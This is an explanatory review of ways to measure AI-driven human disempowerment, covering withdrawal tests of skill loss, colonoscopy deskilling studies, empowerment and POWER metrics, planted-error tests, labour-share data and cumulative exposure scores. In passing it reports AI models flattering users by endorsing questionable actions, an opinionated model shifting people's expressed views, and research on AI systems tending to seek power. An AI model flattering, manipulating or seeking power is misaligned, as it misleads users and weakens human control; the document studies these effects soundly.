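A withdrawal test directly measures how using AI affects what people can do without it. Researchers let one group work with AI and another work without it, then have both groups do the same task without AI. If the groups started out alike, a difference in their performance on that task is an effect of having had the AI. The AI group's earlier scores can't show this effect because they measure the person and the AI together.

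*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such tests with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, the AI group did twelve fraction problems with the chatbot GPT-5 available in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so people could get an answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while people who had never had the AI solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

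Part of that gap may have come from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three with GPT-5's answers, so more of them stayed in. A second experiment avoided this by testing everyone's skill at the start. The gap shrank, with the AI group at 71 percent and the other group at 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76 percent of the final questions correctly and the other group 89 percent, and the AI group skipped more of them.

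How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these two groups may have differed in other ways. The few who said they had ignored the AI solved 89 percent, so they must have differed in some other way from the people without AI, since neither group had used it.

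The experiments show that using an AI that gives answers for ten or fifteen minutes can lower performance immediately afterwards, but they don't show that anyone lost a skill. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, and some may have been annoyed at losing a useful tool. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use. A better withdrawal test would warn people in advance that the tool will be removed, and test them again some weeks later.

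### The colonoscopy study

The best-known workplace evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and can remove adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

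At the end of 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they detected growths fell from 28.4 percent of 795 to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

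However, the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it could have missed some of this difference.

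A change in patients would explain one of the study's results rather well. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, below the 28.4 percent they found before it was introduced. A loss of unaided skill would not obviously lower the detection rate while the AI was helping, whereas a change in patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors' unaided performance had also declined in earlier trials, which made AI look more useful than it was. The difference between 25.3 and 28.4 percent could also be chance, so it isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

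The fall in detection rates may also be partly due to luck, since the two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall, so the missed growths were probably mostly the less dangerous ones.

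Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept the fall but interpret it as "skill reallocation". When AI reliably detects growths, doctors may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel surface and deciding what to do about what they find. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. That is a reasonable plan for a hospital where the AI is always on, but in these examinations it was off, so detection depended on the doctors. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

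*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covered 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had removed it. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

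Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share went from 31.9 percent before the AI to 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same before the AI was introduced and after it was removed. Among the six experienced doctors, the share went from 28.3 to 26.7 to 27.2 percent, with no significant change at any stage. The AI therefore helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, and neither group had clearly gained or lost skill after it was removed.

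This null result is not very precise. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 percent to roughly 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. For that group, the last phase also came an average of about 17 months after the first, and the extra practice could have hidden a loss.

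Both studies may also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline might be temporary and disappear once doctors work without AI again. If so, the Polish doctors had lost something closer to a habit of vigilance than to a skill. The decline would still affect patients examined on days without AI, but a hospital could fix it fairly easily.

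### Students and workers over longer periods

Most of the longer studies concern students. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved their grades on maths practice by 48 percent, but on a later exam without it they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of this loss. In a smaller trial, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help averaged about 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without it.

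Other trials in the same review found gains. Contractor and Reyes let undergraduates use ordinary AI tools to learn a new topic. The students' scores on a test without AI improved by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain lasted at least a week. It was larger for students who had asked the AI to explain things than for those who had it write for them. In a trial by Kestin and colleagues, 194 physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved students' essays but had no clear effect on how much they learned, compared with other kinds of support.

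These results conflict less than they may seem to, because students tend to learn less when the AI does the work that would have taught them something and can learn more when it explains. But trials of this kind can't establish which use will be more common over several years outside an experiment, when nobody is telling students how to use the AI.

Two observational studies offer some evidence that students learn less when they can use AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises work by Strömberg and colleagues, who had data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose, but their closed-book exam scores fell, as did their entrance exam scores. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a commercial maths platform for almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that students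 could easily hand to AI with problems they could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Students spent less time on the problems AI could do and learned less from them. Neither study assigned AI at random, so other changes in how students worked could explain part of the pattern.

For people already in work, the evidence is more mixed. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers. With AI, junior lawyers' drafting improved more than senior lawyers' did. On a later task without AI, the seniors had most of the benefit, and the juniors showed no gain on average. An employer who looked only at the drafts would have wrongly concluded that the juniors were learning faster.

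Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI assistant sometimes broke down, which served as an unplanned withdrawal test. During the outages, agents kept part of the productivity they had gained with the assistant. The developers had trained it on text from the company's best performers, so agents had probably learned some good habits from its suggestions.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills instead of eroding them. This is a reason not to assume that AI will erode its users' skills, but only a partial one, because a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, and a chatbot can take over that decision too.

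### Lost practice and lost agency

Under the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, most of these withdrawal results show lost practice rather than lost agency. The participants who skipped fractions and the developers who did badly on the quiz still knew what they wanted and could act on it. Many of the students had not lost a skill, because they had never acquired it. A missing skill affects someone's agency when they need it to understand their situation. For example, someone who can't work with percentages may be unable to tell whether the loan an assistant recommends is bad.

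The colonoscopy result is an awkward case. A doctor who misses an adenoma has a false belief about the patient, which the definition counts as a degree of disempowerment. But then every medical error would count, which seems too broad. If the Polish doctors' decline was real, they still set their own aims and had the authority to overrule the AI. Their agency would be in doubt if they could no longer tell when the AI was wrong, which the study did not test.

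Direct evidence of lost agency is more limited. The clearest cases are the Claude users who sent a message and then disowned it, but there were few of them and they identified themselves. The nearest experimental evidence is a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, in which writing with an opinionated language model changed the opinions people expressed in their texts. As in the case of the public comment, the texts shifted measurably away from what people would have written alone.

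Research on judgment is mixed. Riva and colleagues report that AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did, even when the actions were questionable, and that users trusted the more flattering models more. But in an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann with 1,500 participants, advice from a somewhat flattering model made economic decisions more accurate where there was a right answer. It also brought people with opposite initial leanings closer together. Those participants deferred to AI to some extent and ended up with more accurate beliefs, so by the definition they were, if anything, empowered.

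Skill and agency can therefore move in opposite directions, so a researcher would need to measure them separately in the same people. At the benefits office, an officer could decide some claims without the AI, which tests her skill. She could review others where the AI's recommendation contains planted errors, which tests whether she can still overrule it. For a third set, she could write down her own view before seeing the recommendation. The researcher could then check how often her final decision matched that view and, when it didn't, whether she could explain what changed her mind. An officer who still knows how to assess a claim but no longer believes her opinion matters might do well on the first test and badly on the other two.

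## Measuring human influence over institutions

Human influence over an institution here means the degree to which outcomes would change if people chose differently. It needs its own measure because an officer at a benefits office could pass every test of skill and judgment and still have no effect on who gets paid, if the software settles each claim regardless of what she writes.

Under this definition, satisfaction with an institution is weak evidence of influence over it. If the office pays exactly the claims that voters want it to pay, voters may be influencing it, or they may just agree with it for now. The difference would appear only if they changed their minds. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes the same problem in simulations where an AI assistant helps one person while another stands by. The bystander can lose the ability to bring about the outcomes they might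 want, even though all those outcomes remain possible. A measure that only lists possible outcomes would miss this loss.

### Influence in bits

Information theory has a measure close to this definition, confusingly called empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, treat the world as a communication channel whose input is a person's actions and whose output is what the person later perceives. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information the actions could carry, in bits.

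Empowerment is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows which action the person took, minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, calculated for the mix of actions that makes this difference largest. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, so someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits.

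The measure covers what people could do, whether or not they do it. Salge and colleagues compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even with no bottle to open. Similarly, a parliament that could repeal a law but chooses not to has kept its influence. The measure is also causal, so records of people's choices and the outcomes that followed are not enough if something else shaped both. For example, a recommendation system might influence both what officers want and what their office does.

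Imagine an office that makes yes-or-no decisions, each of which takes effect. Two outcomes are possible, so it has 1 bit of influence per decision. Now suppose the payment system reverses a quarter of the decisions at random. Someone who knows what the office decided is still unsure of the result, and that uncertainty is

−(0.25 × log₂ 0.25) − (0.75 × log₂ 0.75) ≈ 0.81 bits.

The office's influence is what remains of the original bit, about 0.19.

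Influence falls by four-fifths even though three-quarters of the decisions still take effect, because half the results would match the office's decisions even if the payment system decided every case by coin toss. The office also can't tell which decisions the system reversed. If the system openly took over a quarter of the cases and left the rest alone, the office would keep an average of 0.75 bits per case. By this measure, a hidden loss of control reduces influence much more than an open one of the same size.

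If the system reversed every decision, the figure would rise back to 1 bit, because an office that knew about the reversals could write "no" whenever it meant "yes". The figure would be the same if the office didn't know, even though it would then refuse everyone it meant to pay.

### Power over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take a different approach and define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems would tend to acquire power, but the definition also works for people. Their measure, written POWER, is

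POWER = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over many possible goals, of (V − R).

V is the most value someone could obtain from their present position by pursuing a given goal perfectly. R is the value of that position, which they did nothing to bring about. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later results count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

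For example, suppose each situation has a random value between 0 and 1. Someone stuck in one situation has a POWER of 1/2, the average value. Someone who can choose between two situations and stay in the better one has 2/3, and a third option would raise this to 3/4. Each further option adds less, which seems about right.

The result depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be at a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Anyone applying the measure to the benefits office would have to list what people might want from it. If the list left out changing how the office weighs medical evidence, the office could get a perfect score even though nobody could change that.

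*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far the two approaches can diverge. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. An assistant can either give the person free use of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals or make all four goals attainable. Empowerment is 9 bits with the switches and about 3.7 bits with the goals attainable. A ministry that could redesign every letter the office sends, but not change who gets paid, would likewise appear to have plenty of influence if researchers only counted bits.

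Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a measure that a monitor could calculate from a system's logs. It compares how often people get what they are pursuing with how often they would get it by chance. If 30 percent of claimants who ask for a reassessment receive one, and so do 30 percent of those who don't ask, then asking achieves nothing. The logs must record what each person was trying to get, but an office's records often show only what it gave them.

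Formal measures are easiest to apply in small simulated worlds, where a researcher can list every action and outcome. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) calls empowerment hard to compute and offers an alternative that accounts for what people know about an AI system's actions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines individual scores into a group total, but does not examine one person's ability to affect what others can achieve. This is a large omission for studying institutions, where most influence is over other people.

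### The remote control

The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises an objection to the formal measures. Suppose an AI system hands someone a remote control for the universe but doesn't tell them what the buttons do. They could hardly achieve anything on purpose, yet their empowerment would be enormous because the buttons could produce almost anything. Their POWER would also be enormous, because it assumes that the person acts optimally.

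One kind of evidence the post suggests is whether people can predict important features of a system's behaviour. The minister could propose a rule change and predict which decisions on fifty old claims it would alter. A researcher could then run the claims through the software under the new rule. A minister who did no better than chance would be changing rules without knowing their effects. However, accurate prediction does not guarantee control, since astronomers can predict an eclipse but cannot change it.

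Another method is self-report, which means asking people how much influence they have over an institution. It costs little and may reveal losses that nobody thought to test for, but people can feel in charge when they are not.

The third is to plant errors among an AI system's recommendations, which can expose rubber-stamping, or approval without real review. Researchers need to measure both how many planted errors a reviewer catches and how often the reviewer rejects sound recommendations. In an invented example, two officers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 contain planted errors. The first overturns 36 of the 40 and 19 of the other 960. The second overturns 4 of the 40 and 96 of the 960. The second officer looks more independent because she has overturned 100 recommendations to the first officer's 55. But she rejects 10 percent of good and bad recommendations alike, so her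 decisions don't depend on whether the AI is right.

The test has to run long enough to detect a decline in attention. *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, which argues that repeated approval requests may make people less attentive. An officer who catches every planted error in her first week might miss most of them a year later. Researchers would also have to withdraw the planted cases before they affected a real claimant.

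A commenter on the blog post adds that such tests tend to use errors that are easy to define in advance, and can miss failures of the institution around the reviewer. Officers may spot a mistake but keep quiet because they fear liability, or they may report it and wait months for a response. A better test would track each planted error and check whether the office would have issued the right decision. Officers who caught every error would still have no influence if managers then restored the AI's version.

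### Why adoption is not enough

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* mainly objects that many proposed metrics measure how much people use AI without separating uses that empower them from uses that don't. If everyone has AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may be building what they want faster than before.

Automation can even increase someone's influence. Suppose human officers depart from the ministry's instructions in a quarter of cases, and the ministry can't predict which. By the earlier arithmetic, the ministry has 0.19 bits of influence over each decision. Software that followed its instructions exactly would raise this to 1 bit and reduce the officers' influence to zero. Whether that is good depends on the ministry. Elected ministers could more easily keep their promises, but Kulveit and colleagues count officials' ability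 to bend a rule or refuse an order among the things that tie governments to human interests. If the supplier controlled the software, the ministry might gain no influence at all, even though the share of automated decisions would be the same.

Workplace evidence has a similar gap. EconoTimes describes an April 2026 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on more than 20 companies. In the AI applications it covered, workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. These findings don't show whether the workers gained influence over production or were watching a process they couldn't alter.

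A more direct test would be to change an instruction on purpose and see what happens. The ministry could tell the office to give more weight to letters from a claimant's own doctor, then check how many decisions changed, whether they were the intended ones and how long it took. This test adapts the formal definition and is not an established audit method. It would be harder to run on a whole economy, where researchers mostly have to rely on indicators.

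### Labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Labour's share of income has some of the best data but is easy to misread.

Their paper puts workers' share at around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, citing the Penn World Table, an international dataset. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Most of the gap between the two figures comes from a difference in definitions, so they don't show that workers lost ten percentage points in under two years.

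The two figures differ because they define labour income differently. Their denominators also differ, but GDP, which adds up spending, and gross domestic income, which adds up earnings, are equal in principle. The 49.6 percent covers only employees. A self-employed plumber's earnings are partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and the US accounts put them in a separate category. The Penn World Table estimates the part that is pay for work and adds it to labour's share. If an employed plumber became self-employed, the employee-only measure would fall even if the plumber's work stayed the same.

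Workers received 49.6 percent of US income in the third quarter. By the same measure, they have received at least half in every year since 1929, but 2026 will probably be an exception, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a third figure in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Its measure includes an estimate for the self-employed but covers only businesses outside farming. It leaves out government, where most income is pay because there are no profits. Anyone who compared this 52.8 percent with the 49.6 percent for the following quarter would wrongly conclude that labor's share had collapsed.

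Seeing a trend requires following one series. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the share for nonfarm businesses, which fell from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. The share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so at least nine of the roughly thirteen points lost since 1960 were lost well before ChatGPT existed. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr, quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), dates the start of the decline to 2001. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) attributes the decline to automation, globalisation and weaker unions. These figures suggest that the long stability Kulveit and colleagues describe depends partly on their choice of measure.

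A continued fall in labour's share of income would probably leave workers with less bargaining power, which would fit the theory of gradual disempowerment. Workers would not necessarily be poorer. If an economy grew from 100 to 110 while labour's share fell from 50 to 48 percent, total pay would still rise from 50 to 52.8. The fall also would not show that AI was responsible, which is easier to investigate by comparing groups of workers, as studies of youth employment do.

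Part of a fall in labour's share of income could also come from accounting. Gross domestic income includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment, so heavy spending on computer chips that last only a few years could lower that share without making anyone richer.

A steady labour share would not be very reassuring either. Executives' salaries count as labour income, so the share could stay at 50 percent while a few thousand people earned what millions used to earn. The share also measures who gets the money, which is only loosely related to who decides what the economy produces.

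### Other economic indicators

Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. National accounts don't divide income this way. When a firm replaces a clerk with software, it pays the supplier instead, and that payment is counted as the supplier's own wages, costs and profits. Researchers could estimate AI's share from company accounts, but a fall would be hard to interpret. It might mean that firms had gone back to employing people, or that AI was doing more of the work for less money.

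Two of their other proposed measures are closer to influence as defined here: the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. Companies' records are the obvious source for both. Payment logs could show which purchases a person approved, though a fall in unsupervised spending might only mean that somebody now clicks "approve" on each purchase. Decisions are harder to classify. If a board accepts an AI-written plan for a new factory after ten minutes' discussion, it is unclear who made the decision. Researchers could ask how often the board has rejected or substantially changed such plans, and whether it can explain the ones it accepted.

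### Cultural and political indicators

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely consumed content is made by people, how common and deep people's relationships with AI are, and how ideas spread as AI becomes more prevalent. They also call for tests of AI's ability to persuade people and closer monitoring of its influence on users. *Who's in Charge?* is an example of such monitoring, and its ratings of emotional attachment are also relevant to measuring relationships, but it covers only one company's assistant and examines each conversation separately.

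Counts of content can mislead if they ignore what people watch or read. A million AI-made songs that nobody plays matter less than one AI-written news summary that half the country reads. Even if the counts are weighted by attention, a fall in the human-made share would not necessarily mean people had lost influence over culture. A director with a clear idea of a film might use AI to make every frame and have more control than a studio would have allowed. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* contrasts an artist who realises a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks the result they like best, but both pictures would count as AI-made.

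The share of cultural works made by humans could also stay high while human influence over culture fell. Kulveit and colleagues expect that human creators may increasingly cater to AI systems, much as they already do to recommendation algorithms. For example, humans could compose every song in the charts but write them to suit the software that selects what people hear.

Persuasion tests measure how much an AI system could change people's opinions, but a low score would not show that people had much influence over their culture.

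The first political indicator is the complexity of legislation, a proxy for whether people can understand the law. Many governments publish their statutes, so researchers can measure length, cross-references and reading difficulty over decades. But tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, so complexity alone isn't evidence of AI's influence. A fall in complexity might be an improvement, or it might mean that AI had simplified the wording while the important choices moved into software that no statute describes.

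Another indicator is the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security services. Purchasing records and official disclosures can show which agencies have bought a system, but not how much it influences their decisions. The armed forces are especially hard to assess because much of what they do is secret. If an army reported fewer autonomous weapons, its soldiers might have more say over the use of force, or they might be following AI-generated target lists.

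The last political indicator, whether traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, comes closest to the definition of influence. Turnout is a poor measure of it, because Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue even as they matter less. A better measure is how much policy changes when voters change their minds. Researchers can estimate this by comparing opinion surveys with the laws that later pass, or policy before and after a change of government. If policy responded less over time, voters would have lost influence, but the cause could be public debt, treaties or court rulings rather than AI.

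### Sahoo's index

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes combining such indicators into one number for culture, the Cultural Human Influence Index. "Memetic capture" is Sahoo's term for AI taking over how communities produce, select, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer serves people and they can't recognise what has happened. Sahoo thinks culture needs its own measure because people notice when they lose a job, but may feel no loss when culture changes, since the change can also alter what they want.

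The index is a weighted average of four parts, each between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to 1:

Index = (w₁ × production) + (w₂ × selection) + (w₃ × participation) + (w₄ × diversity)

Production is the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans. Selection is the share of decisions about what to distribute or recommend that have meaningful human oversight, with more weight for channels that reach more people. Participation is the share of social time that people spend with other people rather than with AI. Diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture (in language, style and values) with that of human culture in the same place, and is capped at 1.

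Sahoo gives no measured scores, so the figures below are invented. A company launches an AI companion in twenty more languages, and each version follows local customs. AI-made culture becomes more varied, and people spend more of their social time with AI.

| Part | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Selection | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Participation | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Diversity | 0.50 | 0.70 |
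| **Index, equal weights** | **0.70** | **0.70** |

The index does not change, even though the share of social time people spend with AI has tripled from 10 to 30 percent. It would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 if participation had a weight of 0.4 and diversity a weight of 0.1. The choice of weights therefore determines whether the index shows a decline. Sahoo would leave that choice to citizens' assemblies, which is more defensible than leaving it to experts or companies, and would also watch each part separately for sudden falls. But if the parts are useful only when watched separately, it is unclear what the total adds.

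Diversity and participation are both ratios, which can make their scores misleading. Diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human culture, so it rises when human culture becomes less varied. If AI-made culture has a variety score of 2 and human culture a score of 4, diversity is 0.5. If the human score then falls to 2.5, diversity rises to 0.8. Sahoo acknowledges that the baseline may shift and would have the assemblies recalibrate it. Someone who sees a friend for an hour a month and never talks to AI gets a perfect participation score.

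Selection counts oversight as meaningful only if a person has the authority to overrule the algorithm and does so more often than some minimum rate. An officer who overturns good and bad recommendations alike could meet that standard, while a careful editor with an excellent algorithm might not, because few of its recommendations would need overruling. It would be better to plant errors among the recommendations and measure how many the reviewer catches.

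### A public dashboard

The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to give the public a collection of important metrics of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, alongside recent news about gradual disempowerment. This is sensible because the relevant figures are scattered across statistical agencies, companies and academic papers.

AI's influence and human influence can rise or fall together. Both could rise when software helps a ministry carry out its policies more exactly, and both could fall if an institution became so complicated that nobody could direct it. A dashboard of AI's influence will mostly measure adoption unless it also includes evidence that people can still change outcomes, such as the results of planted-error tests. The news feed shares a weakness with incident reports, since it favours events that happened on a particular day.

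A site that tracks slow change also has to preserve its old figures. A copy of the page archived in May 2026 has the headings but no values, because the page loads those separately. If the site's owners revised an indicator or stopped updating it, readers could not recover its earlier values from copies like this. The owners could solve this with little effort by publishing dated, downloadable figures and noting every change in method.

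## Adding up exposure to AI over time

A dashboard can show how much a society relies on AI this month, but not how long each person has relied on it. A claims officer who began delegating claims to AI last month and one who began five years ago would add the same amount to this month's figures, though the second has had far longer to forget how to assess a claim. Epidemiologists have the same problem with smoke and dust, and usually deal with it by multiplying the intensity of an exposure by its duration.

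### Pack-years and job-exposure matrices

The best-known total of this kind is the pack-year. Someone who smokes a pack of 20 cigarettes a day for 20 years has 20 pack-years, and so does someone who smokes two packs a day for ten years. If the habit changes, researchers add up the periods, so half a pack a day for ten years followed by two packs a day for five makes 15. Liu, Shaddick and Zidek (2016), in *Incorporating High-Dimensional Exposure Modelling into Studies of Air Pollution and Health*, give the general form:

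Cumulative exposure at time t = ∫₀ᵗ Z(u) du

Z(u) is the intensity of the exposure at time u. With daily or weekly records, the integral becomes a sum in which every past day or week has equal weight. *Modeling exposure–lag–response associations with distributed lag non-linear models* (Gasparrini, 2013) treats this as a special case of models in which the weight depends on how long ago the exposure happened.

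Pack-years count doubling the cigarettes smoked per day the same as doubling the years of smoking, which is badly wrong for lung cancer. According to Doll and Peto's 1978 equation for lung cancer in a cohort of British doctors, going from 20 to 40 cigarettes a day roughly triples the rate of the disease, while doubling the time spent smoking multiplies it by more than 20. Two men with 40 pack-years each can therefore have very different risks. Researchers still use pack-years because smokers can usually supply both numbers and risk does rise with the total.

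Few workers can say how much dust they have breathed, so epidemiologists estimate it with a job-exposure matrix, a table with occupations down the side and periods across the top. Each cell gives the estimated exposure for that job in that period. The researcher looks up each job a person has held, multiplies the estimated exposure by the years spent in it, and adds the results. In an invented example, a stonecutter breathes air containing 0.2 milligrams of silica per cubic metre for ten years, then 0.05 milligrams for another 20 after the quarry installs water sprays. The total is 2 + 1 = 3 milligram-years per cubic metre.

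Ge, Peters and colleagues used such a matrix in a 2020 study of silica and lung cancer. They pooled 14 case-control studies from Europe and Canada, with 16,901 people who had lung cancer and 20,965 who did not. Their matrix gave silica exposure by occupation, period and region. The odds of lung cancer were about 15 percent higher in the group with the lowest cumulative exposure than in people who had never worked with silica, and 45 percent higher in the group with the highest. The odds also rose with exposure among people who had never smoked.

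A matrix gives everyone in a cell the same value, so a stonecutter who always wore a mask gets the same estimate as one who never did. But the estimate does not depend on people's memories of the dust, which may be different for those with lung cancer because they have thought about it more.

### From dust to decisions

For AI, the intensity has to describe how much judgment people hand over. The calculation below is an adaptation that nobody has validated, and all its numbers are invented. In the example, an officer at the benefits office is responsible for 100 decisions a week, 60 about the wording of letters and 40 about whether claimants qualify for payments.

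The first step is to separate the tasks, because an officer may delegate one almost completely and another hardly at all. The second is to calculate the share of judgment the officer delegates. Here the AI system makes 54 of the wording decisions and 10 of the eligibility decisions, or 64 percent of the total.

The next step is to weight the decisions by their stakes. A refused payment matters more than a clumsy sentence, so suppose each decision about eligibility counts ten times as much as one about wording. The week's decisions are then worth 60 + 400 = 460 points, of which the AI accounts for 54 + 100 = 154, or 33 percent.

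The fourth step is to account for whether a person can override the AI's decisions. The officer reads every letter before it goes out, but the software settles its ten claims before she sees them. If decisions she can still change get half weight, the letters contribute 27 points and the claims contribute 100.

| | Letters | Claims | AI's share of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions made by AI | 54 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 64% |
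| Weighted by stakes | 54 of 60 | 100 of 400 | 33% |
| Half weight where the officer can override | 27 of 60 | 100 of 400 | 28% |

The last step is to add up exposure over time. A decision-week is a week in which someone hands over every decision to AI and can override none of them. The example week adds 0.28 decision-weeks, and fifty weeks like it add about 14.

The weights also change which task appears to contribute most to the officer's exposure. Letters make up 84 percent of the AI's raw decisions but 21 percent of the final score. A manager who wanted to reduce that exposure would start with the letters if she had only the raw count, but with the claims if she had the weighted score.

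The weights for stakes and override are both open to dispute. An eligibility decision has much higher stakes for the claimant than for the officer, so a study of claimants might need different weights from a study of officers. The right weight for override depends on the outcome being studied. The officer's power to reverse a decision clearly reduces the concern about who controls payments, but it may do little to keep her from losing her skill. The Polish colonoscopy doctors could ignore the AI's marks on every image, but their detection rate may still have fallen.

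The override measure also has to reflect the opportunity to override, which includes authority, information and enough time to check. Whether the officer catches mistakes is an outcome, so it does not belong in the exposure score. Researchers who publish such a score should also publish its parts so others can change the weights. For people who use AI mainly for advice, researchers might replace the delegated share with a rating of disempowerment potential.

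### Hours of use

Hours of use would be much easier to collect than records of who makes the decisions, but they are a poor substitute. The best evidence of this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (an AI system that can act, for example by editing files and running commands). According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but that figure doesn't show who decides. To find out, the researchers had a model list the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20 percent of the execution decisions (how to do it).

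Time spent with AI can even fall as delegation rises. In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic compared blog posts written in different products. The median conversation that produced a post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the ordinary chat window or in Cowork, an agent for office work, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single prompt. A user who worked through a post over many rounds would have spent more time with the AI than one who sent a single prompt, despite delegating less.

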